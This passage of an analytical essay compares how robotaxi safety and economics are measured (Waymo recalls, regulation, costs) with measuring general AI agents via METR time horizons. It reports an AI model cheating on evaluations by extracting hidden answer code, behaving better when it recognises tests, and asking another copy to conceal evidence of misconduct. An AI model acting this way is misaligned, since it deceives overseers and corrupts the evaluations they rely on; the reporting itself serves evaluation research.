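Counting a software agent's mistakes per hour can mislead, because agents work at different speeds. They usually finish a task several times faster than people do, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Suppose two agents each make one serious mistake per 100 tasks, but one takes an hour per task and the other takes ten minutes. Per hour, the faster agent looks six times as dangerous, though it does no more damage for the same work. Counting mistakes per task avoids this problem, but tasks vary enormously in length, and some instructions to an assistant, such as "watch my inbox while I'm away", have no natural length.

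A general agent's mistakes are also harder to spot than a taxi's crashes. A taxi's sensors pick up very slight contacts. Of the crashes that Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 per cent changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. A software agent's mistake may surface months later, after other people have changed the same code. An assistant may decline an invitation that its user would have accepted, and the user may never find out. Counting obvious disasters, such as a payment to the wrong account or a private document sent to a stranger, would still be worthwhile, but it would miss most of the ways an assistant can serve its user badly.

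No public agency records how often office workers make mistakes such as misjudging an invitation, so there is no human rate to compare with an agent's. It also isn't clear which workers should set that rate, since a secretary who has known her employer for ten years will make fewer of these mistakes than a temp on his first day.

### Task length as a common unit

The nearest thing to a common unit is the time a skilled person needs for a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. For OpenAI's model o3 this came to about 110 minutes. METR measures it as follows:

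1. It collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check.
2. It pays people with about five years' experience, on average, to attempt most of the tasks. The geometric mean of their successful times gives the length of each task. For the rest it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks.
3. The agent attempts every task six times.
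4. Software and human reviewers look for attempts in which the agent cheated, and METR rescores them.
5. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

The curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*)))

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. With *β* at 0.6, roughly its average on METR's original tasks, each doubling of the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

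A 99 per cent horizon would be more useful, since few people would ride in a taxi that completed only half its trips. On this curve it is about 1/200 of the 50 per cent horizon, or a little over three minutes for a model whose 50 per cent horizon is 11.3 hours. If the agent instead failed at a constant rate per hour, the 99 per cent horizon would be about ten minutes. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because estimating it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on the method and on any broken tasks.

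METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumed a constant failure rate when it applied the time-horizon measure to Tesla's driver-assistance software. It counted an hour without a disengagement, when the human takes over, as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements come every *k* minutes on average, the chance of lasting *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/*k*), so the 50% time horizon is 0.69*k* minutes. Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months on this measure, compared with every two to six months for software and reasoning tests. METR noted that the average time between failures was already a valid measure for driving.

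A failure rate per hour of work would not be valid for agents. In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the risk therefore depends on which task the agent has, so an hour of work does not carry a fixed risk the way a mile does.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and what counts as success

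METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

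| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and even the interval around the lowest figure extends well past 16 hours.

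Road statistics also vary by source. IIHS's and Waymo's injury rates for San Francisco's human drivers differ fivefold, but researchers can narrow that gap by comparing the same streets. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24-fold on a single set of tasks, and closing it requires deciding what counts as success.

The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed them and found that the growth rate changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow. METR's figures are therefore better evidence that models are improving than of how far any particular model can be trusted.

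METR's newer work includes more tasks that a program can't score. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to real work, but a person has to decide what counts as success.

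### A changing mix of work

Traffic is regular enough to model. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that learns ordinary driving from recorded traffic and gives each hazard, such as a jaywalking pedestrian, a probability based on real crash data. It then concentrates testing on rare, dangerous moments, which the researchers say lets them estimate a crash rate a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster. Nobody has comparable probabilities for what people ask agents to do. The requests also change as agents improve, because users hand over harder work once the easy work goes well.

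An agent's overall success rate depends heavily on its mix of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents working alone succeeded at an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If these tasks made up 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the work, the overall success rate would be 65 per cent. If the first and last shares were swapped, the same agents would succeed at 32 per cent. Waymo can correct for a similar problem by weighting its benchmark according to where its taxis drive, but that requires knowing how much people drive in each place.

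OpenAI's figures also suggest that tests overstate what agents can do. In October its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to those two points gives a 50 per cent horizon of roughly two hours, far below even the lowest reading for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from similar company data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI estimated both the successes and the human times, and its staff may have used different models. But METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and says agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

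### One flaw in every copy

Suppose a thousand copies of an agent each handle 100 tasks a day, and on average one task in 1,000 goes badly wrong. If the failures are independent, about 100 happen every day, and the operator soon knows the rate. Now suppose the same average comes from a single flaw. On one day in 1,000, an unusual event, such as a change to a common file format, triggers the flaw and ruins every task that day. The operator has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures in the first 100 days.

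Ten million tasks without a failure would seem to put the failure rate below 3 in 10 million, by the reasoning RAND used to get its figure of 275 million miles. But the true average is more than 3,000 times higher. The operator has only 100 independent observations, one for each day, which can't rule out a disastrous day every month or so.

People differ, so they tend to make different mistakes. One clerk may misread a form that the next reads correctly. People sometimes make the same mistake, for instance when a manual is wrong or a fraudulent email is convincing, but usually somebody notices and warns the rest. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds wording that makes one copy reveal private data can send it to all of them the same day.

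Taxis running the same software release share its flaws too. Waymo's cars asked for help at the same time when San Francisco's traffic signals went out, and several of them passed stopped school buses in Austin. Crashes are still close to independent, because most require someone else to do something dangerous at a particular place and moment, and a taxi can only hit what is near it, though a bad release could change this. Waymo's 271 million miles also cover many versions of the software, so they are better evidence about the company's release process than about its newest release. For both taxis and agents, shared software has the advantage that a single fix can repair every copy.

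### When a model recognises a test

Crash statistics come from real trips, so a car can't improve them by behaving differently in a test. Tests before release are more vulnerable to this. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them, until American regulators exposed it in 2015. People wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

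In June 2026, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, but gave no figure for how often the model recognised a test. That figure matters because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 100, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is one in 1,000. If a later version recognises 99 tests in 100, the measured rate falls tenfold to one in 10,000, although the model still misbehaves in one real task in 100.

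METR therefore says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to evade detection. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to penalise GPT-5.6 Sol in training for what it writes in its reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. But METR thinks that ruling out successful evasion requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test doesn't provide.

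### Safety cases, incident reports and staged release

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, doesn't need a crash rate. Waymo checks each candidate release against approval guidelines before the software drives the public. The company's safety case describes the system, the methods and measures used to validate it, and the results, as evidence that no unreasonable risk remains. One method is to compare the software's collision avoidance with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger. Crash statistics collected later show whether the argument was right.

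METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol contains part of a safety case for an agent. METR concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. Because its time-horizon estimate was unusable, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Arguing that a model is safe because it lacks an ability gets harder as models improve, and robotaxi companies could never argue this way, because any car can kill someone. METR also warns against treating its work as formal oversight. OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

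Incident reporting carries over to general agents more easily than crash rates do, because one well-described failure can reveal a flaw that every copy shares, even if nobody knows how often it occurs. NHTSA can investigate if it suspects gaps in the taxi companies' crash reports. OpenAI gave METR an account of internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy to conceal evidence of misconduct, but under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI also thinks AI companies should have to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development. These would measure the pace of progress, not harm, so they could not replace a list of failures that every company must report.

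Staged release, in which a developer starts with a few users and adds more, resembles Waymo's expansion from one neighbourhood to the next. Suppose 1,000 people each give an agent ten tasks a day for 30 days and nothing serious goes wrong. If failures are independent, the serious failure rate is probably below one in 100,000 tasks. At ten million tasks a day, that could still mean 100 serious failures daily, so the result justifies a larger trial but not a full launch. The trial is also a weak test of how the agent handles fraudsters, who may ignore it until it has millions of users.

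### A refund assistant with four actions

Some agents can have an equivalent of a crash rate. Suppose an online shop's assistant can only give a refund, refuse one, ask for a receipt, or pass the request to a person. The unit of exposure is a request, and the bad event is a decision that breaks the shop's written policy, which auditors can check on a random sample. The human benchmark is the error rate of the staff who did the job before.

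Showing an improvement takes much less data here than on the road. To show a 20 per cent improvement, RAND's method requires enough requests or miles for people to have had about 124 failures. If the staff got 2 per cent of decisions wrong, and the shop knows that figure well, 6,200 audited requests would be enough. For road deaths, the same test takes 11 billion miles.

It is harder to keep conditions stable and failures independent. A customer who invents a story that fools the assistant can post it online, and thousands of people may use it before the next audit. The shop can't prevent this entirely, but it can limit the damage. If it caps automatic refunds at $200 each and 50 an hour, a flaw in the assistant costs at most $10,000 an hour until somebody notices.

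The model inside the assistant may be as general as any other, but the auditors can count its wrong decisions because the shop has fixed what the assistant can do and written down what a wrong decision is. If the shop also let it offer unhappy customers "whatever seems fair", the auditors would have no policy to check those offers against, and they might disagree about whether a $50 voucher was sensible or a waste of money.

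## What the long tail cost, and who could repay it

Alphabet's shareholders have so far paid for most of the miles that made Waymo's safety measurable. The early work was relatively cheap. According to a document from Waymo's lawsuit against Uber, Google spent about $1.1 billion on its self-driving project between 2009 and 2015, by which time its test cars could handle ordinary traffic. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Other Bets, the Alphabet division that contains Waymo, had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

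The division also sells internet connections, so its accounts are only a rough guide to Waymo's. Its loss had grown from $1.43 billion a year earlier, while its revenue had grown only 8 per cent, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Waymo's weekly rides grew much faster, from an average of about 290,000 in 2025 to more than 500,000, so either the division's other businesses shrank or Waymo's fares fell.

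Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced in February that the company had raised $16 billion in equity at a valuation of $126 billion, including the new money. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) put Alphabet's share at $13 billion, though Waymo gave no exact terms. If that is right, outside investors paid about $3 billion for 2.4 per cent of the company, and the valuation reflects the price they accepted for a small stake.

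In October Waymo borrowed $5 billion, its first debt. *Complement our equity financing with debt* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. That margin alone costs $262 million a year, or about $10 per ride at 500,000 rides a week. Part of the money raised will buy cars and start service in new cities. Adding it to Alphabet's losses would count some dollars twice, because it also pays for those losses.

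General Motors bought the self-driving company Cruise in 2016 and stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024. Press reports put GM's total spending on Cruise at more than $10 billion, including the cars and the San Francisco taxi service. GM blamed the time and money still needed to expand, and growing competition. It kept some of the engineers to work on driver assistance, so not all of that money was lost. The full cost of driverless taxis includes what was spent by companies that failed. To break even on average, a firm with an even chance of success must earn back twice its development cost if it succeeds.

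Even a very narrow operating domain was expensive for Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for trucks. It had a net loss of about $750 million in 2024, including stock-based pay, and had no driverless trucks in commercial service that year. It started commercial driverless service in 2025 on a single route between Dallas and Houston.

### Where the money goes

Alphabet doesn't publish a breakdown of Waymo's spending, but the categories are clear enough from how the company works. The most important thing about each category is what makes it grow.

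| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Driving data, training and simulation | New kinds of situation and new software releases |
| Maps and local test driving | Each new city, and changes to its roads |
| Cars, sensors and onboard computers | Each additional car |
| Depots, charging, cleaning and local staff | Each new city, then the number of cars there |
| Remote assistance | The number of cars on the road and how often they need help |

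A company can spread the first cost over every ride it sells, but it pays many of the others again in each city. In February 2026, Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, or roughly 67,000 in each. By October, TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026) reported more than 500,000 in 15 areas, or about 33,000 in each. New cities start small, so the lower average is not a sign of failure, but it left each depot and local team with about half as many rides, on average, to cover its costs.

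The cars were also somewhat less busy. Waymo had 3,000 vehicles in February, or about 19 rides per vehicle per day. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the driverless fleet at 4,488 in November, or about 16 rides per vehicle per day at October's volume, though some of those vehicles may not have been carrying passengers yet.

### Buying the last part of the tail with people

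A company can pay engineers to teach its software to handle a rare situation, or pay a person to answer a question remotely when the situation comes up. Remote assistance is usually cheaper for the rarest situations, and it lets a company launch before the software can handle everything.

According to Waymo (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or 1.8 minutes of paid time per ride. At an assumed $30 an hour, remote assistance costs about 90 cents a ride.

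The ratio of remote operators to vehicles makes a large difference to the cost of a ride. Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 agents on duty, at a cost of about $12.60 a ride. A driver would cost roughly the same, so Waymo would save little.

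A staffing ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help. Ed Markey, a US senator, asked seven operators about this in February 2026. Waymo said it keeps detailed records but declined to give the number of requests per mile, calling it "not material", The Verge reported. The Verge also reported that some of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. In replies published by Markey's office, Aurora wrote that its remote staff can advise a truck but can't drive it, and that the truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. Waymo's staff also advise and don't steer, except that a special team could prompt a stuck car to creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane. Waymo had used this exception only in training.

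Remote assistance is cheap as long as the requests are spread out. If 700 cars ask for help at once and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents need five minutes to reach the last car, which may be blocking a junction. The power cut in San Francisco produced such a queue. A company that wants to avoid these queues has to staff for its worst hour, so an estimate based on the average number of requests understates its staffing cost.

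### What was left in the tail in 2026

Waymo's recalls show which situations its software still got wrong after 17 years of work. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, and the remedy can be a software update.

- **School buses.** In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some that had stopped for a bus would set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes. On 9 November 2026 the regulator began to investigate whether the fix had worked, since most of the violations came after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.
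- **Floods.** On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected what might be impassable water on a 40 mph road, slowed down, and drove on into it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, the interim remedy is a smaller operating domain. Waymo used weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood.
- **Freeway construction.** Six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated 3,871 vehicles between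 16 and 29 June and arranged for more remote assistance in such zones.
- **Police hand signals.** One of two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished that update on 6 November.

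The other November recall was again for driving into closed freeway lanes. Three Waymo taxis had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and noted that the incidents happened after Waymo's earlier fixes. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

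These situations are familiar to any experienced driver, and Waymo's cars had surely met thousands of construction zones and thousands of school buses. The cars had trouble with variations, such as a closure marked only by cones on a night when something else on the road also looked dangerous.

The earlier calculations assumed that the invented fleet could handle every kind of situation it had already met. The recalls are also evidence against that assumption, because Waymo's cars entered construction zones after the company had twice made changes to prevent it. If a fix works only half the time, a fleet has to fix each situation twice on average, and the long tail costs correspondingly more.

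Waymo's flood remedy shows the alternative, which is to stop driving where the problem occurs. It took a day and needed no new driving skill. But a smaller operating domain means fewer or worse rides. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) points out that losing California's freeways could change the taxis' routes, the length of rides, and their cost compared with Uber or Lyft.

### A break-even example

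How many rides would repay the development cost? The inputs here are illustrative, because Waymo doesn't publish the real ones. Suppose development cost $20 billion, which is the right order of magnitude given what Waymo has raised, and the company wants it back over ten years. At 500,000 rides a week, or 26 million a year, each ride has to contribute

$20 billion / (10 × 26 million) ≈ $77

Investors also want a return. At 8 per cent a year, the annual payment needed to repay $20 billion over ten years rises from $2 billion to about $2.98 billion.

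| Rides a week | Development cost per ride | With an 8 per cent return |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $77 | $115 |
| 1 million (Waymo's target for the end of 2026) | $38 | $57 |
| 5 million | $8 | $11 |

The amount a ride can contribute depends on the labour it saves. Waymo's cars drove about ten miles per ride in February, including those without a passenger. At 20 mph that is half an hour, and a driver at $24 an hour would cost $12. But Waymo also has costs that an ordinary taxi firm doesn't. These might be $1 a ride for remote assistance, $2 for sensors and computers (about $60,000 per car, spread over five years), and $2 for the cleaning, charging and parking that a driver would otherwise do. That leaves $7 a ride.

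At $7 a ride, Waymo would need about 286 million rides a year to recover $2 billion, or 5.5 million a week, which is eleven times its volume in October 2026. With the 8 per cent return it would need 8.2 million a week. These volumes are large but not absurd, since Uber reported about 11 billion trips worldwide in 2024, including deliveries. Cheaper sensors, which Tesla is counting on, would not be enough on their own, because removing the whole $2 would raise the contribution to $9 and cut the required volume by only about a fifth.

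The calculation treats development as finished, which it isn't. If keeping the software safe costs another $1 billion a year, the required volume rises by half.

### Do driverless taxis pay yet?

Karpathy suspects that the cars still depend on people out of sight. Waymo's staffing figure removes most of the grounds for that suspicion, because one agent for 43 vehicles can't be driving them. But Waymo hasn't disclosed how often the cars request help, so we don't know how much they depend on it.

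Waymo has publicly answered his other doubt, whether the service was economical, mostly by pointing to growth. Its February announcement presented the $16 billion as a sign that driverless transport at scale had arrived. The investment shows that some experienced investors expect profits eventually. But before the October loan, a source told Octus, a credit-news service, that the loan would be one of the largest financings on record for an "EBITDA-negative" company, meaning one that loses money even before counting interest, tax and the wear on its equipment.

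Alphabet's accounts suggest that Waymo was still far from profitable. If it gave 6.5 million rides in the third quarter of 2026 and accounted for all of its division's revenue and loss, it took in about $57 a ride and lost about $315. Both figures are too high, since the division's other businesses contributed to them, but the gap is wide enough to support Karpathy's claim about the company as a whole.

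He could still be wrong about an established city. A company opening nine new areas and developing new software would report heavy losses even if every ride in Phoenix covered its costs. Only separate accounts for Phoenix would show whether rides there do, and Waymo hasn't published any.

### Which other work could repay a cost like this

The same sum works for any narrow system. It pays when

(annual repayment + annual upkeep) / tasks a year < labour saved per task − running cost per task

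So the best candidates are occupations with a very large wage bill, in which one system can do the work everywhere. The table gives a rough wage bill for each occupation, which is the number of jobs multiplied by median pay, using rounded 2024 US figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The last column gives the number of jobs whose pay adds up to $2 billion a year, which is the repayment in the taxi example before any return or running costs.

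| Occupation | Jobs | Median pay | Wage bill | Jobs needed to cover $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 2.2 million | $57,000 | $125 billion | 35,000 (1.6%) |
| Customer service representatives | 2.8 million | $43,000 | $120 billion | 47,000 (1.7%) |
| Air traffic controllers | 24,000 | $145,000 | $3.5 billion | 14,000 (57%) |

Air traffic control is too small a market to repay an investment as large as the one in driverless taxis, though its strict procedures and limited vocabulary should suit a narrow system. A developer would have to replace more than half the controllers in the country to recover that much money.

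The trucking market is easily large enough to repay the cost of handling rare situations, and freeway driving between depots is much the same in Texas as in Arizona. But truck drivers also inspect loads, couple trailers and deal with customers, and that work is less uniform than the driving. A company that automates the freeway portion saves only the driver's freeway hours and still has to pay someone at each end.

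Customer service has almost as large a wage bill as trucking, but an airline's staff and a bank's staff follow different rules and use different records. Suppose the occupation divides into 2,000 kinds of job with 1,400 workers each. Each kind would have a wage bill of about $60 million a year, too little to repay $2 billion.

General training changes this calculation more than any saving on staff or equipment. The developer of a general model pays once to train it in language and common knowledge, and recovers the cost by charging thousands of customers for each use. A company that automates one kind of customer service pays those charges plus the cost of adapting the model to its own rules. If adaptation costs $5 million a year, the company recovers it by saving the work of about 116 of the 1,400 people, before usage charges. Robot researchers hope for a similar saving from training one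 model on many robots.

General training can't spread across customers the cost of finding the failures that matter in a particular job, fixing them and proving that they are gone. A single firm can afford this where an auditor can check 6,200 refund decisions. Driving is at the other extreme. Waymo's cars were already using a model trained with Gemini in 2025, but in 2026 the company still had to work on floods, cones and police hand signals one at a time.

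## Regulation and liability as causes of narrowness

A regulator took Waymo's driverless cars off California's freeways, but Waymo itself took them off freeways in other states. If most of the limits on driverless taxis came from regulators, we could learn little from them about driving, and even less about other work.

If law is the main reason self-driving services are narrow, we would expect a company to serve almost any road in a state with light rules, and to quickly fill whatever area the regulator approves in a strict one. If the main reason is the difficulty of driving, we would expect a company to set similar limits in both states and stop well short of what the law allows. Lawsuits complicate the comparison because crash victims can sue in every state. A company that fears lawsuits will be cautious in lenient states too, and from outside it will look the same as a company whose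 software isn't good enough.

### Who must prove what

California has some of the strictest rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the vehicles, and its Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service. Cities can't approve, refuse or tailor either one, as Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, reports, though local officials in San Diego want more control. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the maker of a driverless taxi must do four main things:

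1. Test the cars for at least 50,000 autonomous miles throughout the domain where it intends to operate. The law firm summary Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) puts the total at 100,000 miles, because companies test first with a driver and then without one.
2. Declare the operating domain, and certify that the cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it.
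3. Submit a safety case, which the DMV may show to outside experts.
4. Prove that it can pay court judgments, through insurance, a bond or its own funds.

The maker chooses the domain, and none of these steps caps its size. Widening it later takes an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles, which ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish in 25 days. The paperwork probably delays a company more than the driving does, since Covington counts seven kinds of change that need a modified permit, including changes to the days of operation. The California DMV can also shrink a domain, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among the agency's powers.

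Texas requires much less. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, a company must state in writing that its cars meet federal standards, carry a recorder and insurance, and can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system fails. It must also file a plan for police and fire crews. The state must approve any application that meets these requirements, and cities may not add their own rules. The state can restrict cars that endanger the public, but it must normally give the company time to fix the problem first.

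| Place | What a company must show before it runs taxis without a driver | Must it declare an operating domain? |
|---|---|---|
| California | 100,000 test miles, a safety case, ability to pay judgments | Yes |
| Texas | Written statements, insurance, a plan for emergency crews | Not among the items the statute lists |
| Florida | Insurance, federal compliance, ability to stop safely; no state permit | No |
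| Nevada | An application that state commissioners approve | Yes |
| United Kingdom, under the 2024 Act | That the car can drive itself safely and legally | Yes |
| European Union | That the vehicle type passes tests and an audit | Yes, as a predefined area or route |

In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to operate in the county around Las Vegas. It capped Tesla's fleet at 5,000 cars in the first year and the other two at 1,000 each.

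American federal rules mostly concern the vehicle. Carmakers certify that their own models meet the safety standards, and no federal agency tests how well the software drives before the public rides in the car. A design without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption. As of 2025, a maker could sell at most 2,500 exempt vehicles a year, which limits their number but not where they can drive.

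Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which a self-driving feature may operate. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot taxi services earlier.

European rules come closest to requiring narrowness. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles covers passenger vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and automated parking, so it would not cover a taxi that could go anywhere. UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply, allows automated lane-keeping only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Regulators later raised its original speed limit of 60 km/h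 to 130 km/h. A broader UN regulation, which a working party approved in draft in January 2026, relies on safety cases and audits of the maker instead of a list of road types.

### Where companies stop short of the law

When Tesla opened its Austin taxi service in June 2025, Texas already allowed cars to drive themselves with nobody aboard. According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, companies didn't need a state authorisation until 28 May 2026. Tesla still chose to put an employee in every taxi as a supervisor for about seven months, until January 2026.

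Tesla's Texas fleet has since grown quickly. According to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026), the state's register listed 42 Tesla taxis in late May and 1,302 on 10 November, five more than Waymo, though not every registered car was carrying passengers. But the service still covers only a limited area, which Tesla was extending to Austin's northern suburbs, Round Rock and Cedar Park, in early December, as Kothari reports. The statute didn't keep the taxis out of those suburbs, or off the faster roads that Tesla was still only planning to use. Tesla's head of AI called the main obstacles technical, even though he had a strong incentive to blame regulators.

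Nevada provides a small test of regulation's effect, because its commissioners approved Tesla and Waymo on the same day. Waymo opened in Las Vegas that summer. Tesla had permission for five times as many cars but still listed the city as "soon" in late October.

Waymo also does less than it is allowed to. In August 2026 California's utilities commission approved its service across the rest of the Bay Area, in Sacramento, and from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that the company would expand gradually, starting with San Diego. The commission had allowed Waymo to carry the public on freeways in March 2024, but according to Engadget the company started only in November 2025. According to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, the cars used freeways in five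 of Waymo's 13 areas before the ban. Austin was the only one of the five in Texas, although the same law covers the whole state.

The November ban itself resulted from failures of driving skill. The DMV told CBS News that it would review the ban once Waymo provided evidence that its cars could detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order covered only California. Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, perhaps because it feared lawsuits or other regulators as well as more mistakes.

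Law explains some of the differences between places. Waymo opened in San Diego soon after the utilities commission approved it, but the DMV had approved the same area the year before, so waiting for the second approval probably delayed the opening by months. Kothari notes that most of Tesla's taxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than California, where Tesla's cars still need a safety driver.

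The Bay Area rules don't shut out newcomers, however. Uber began testing driverless taxis there in November, according to *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Tesla either can't yet produce the evidence California requires or has focused on states that don't require it. Only the first possibility would be evidence about how hard driving is.

If a company builds one product for the whole country, the strictest state's rules could shape its behaviour everywhere. This is plausible for Waymo, which has a valuable California permit to protect. It is much less plausible for Tesla, which has kept its limits in Texas even though it has no driverless service in California to lose.

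The law has a clearer effect on supervision. *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that Tesla needed no permit to run its Cybercab taxis in New York because each had a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat, while Waymo went through an extensive approval process. Seattle also requires permits only for Level 3 and above, according to West Seattle Blog's *What SDOT says about those Cybercab sightings* (2026). A company can therefore use a human driver and keep a wide domain, or remove the driver and ask for permission, which often means declaring a domain.

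Texas may soon allow a clearer test of whether regulation is what confines self-driving cars to mapped areas. Tesla has invited a few customers near Austin to buy a Cybercab for personal use, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*, and the Texas DMV's *SB 2807 LE Handout* says the new requirements don't apply to personal use. If Tesla confines those cars to a mapped area too, the permit system can't be the reason.

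### Who pays when nobody is driving

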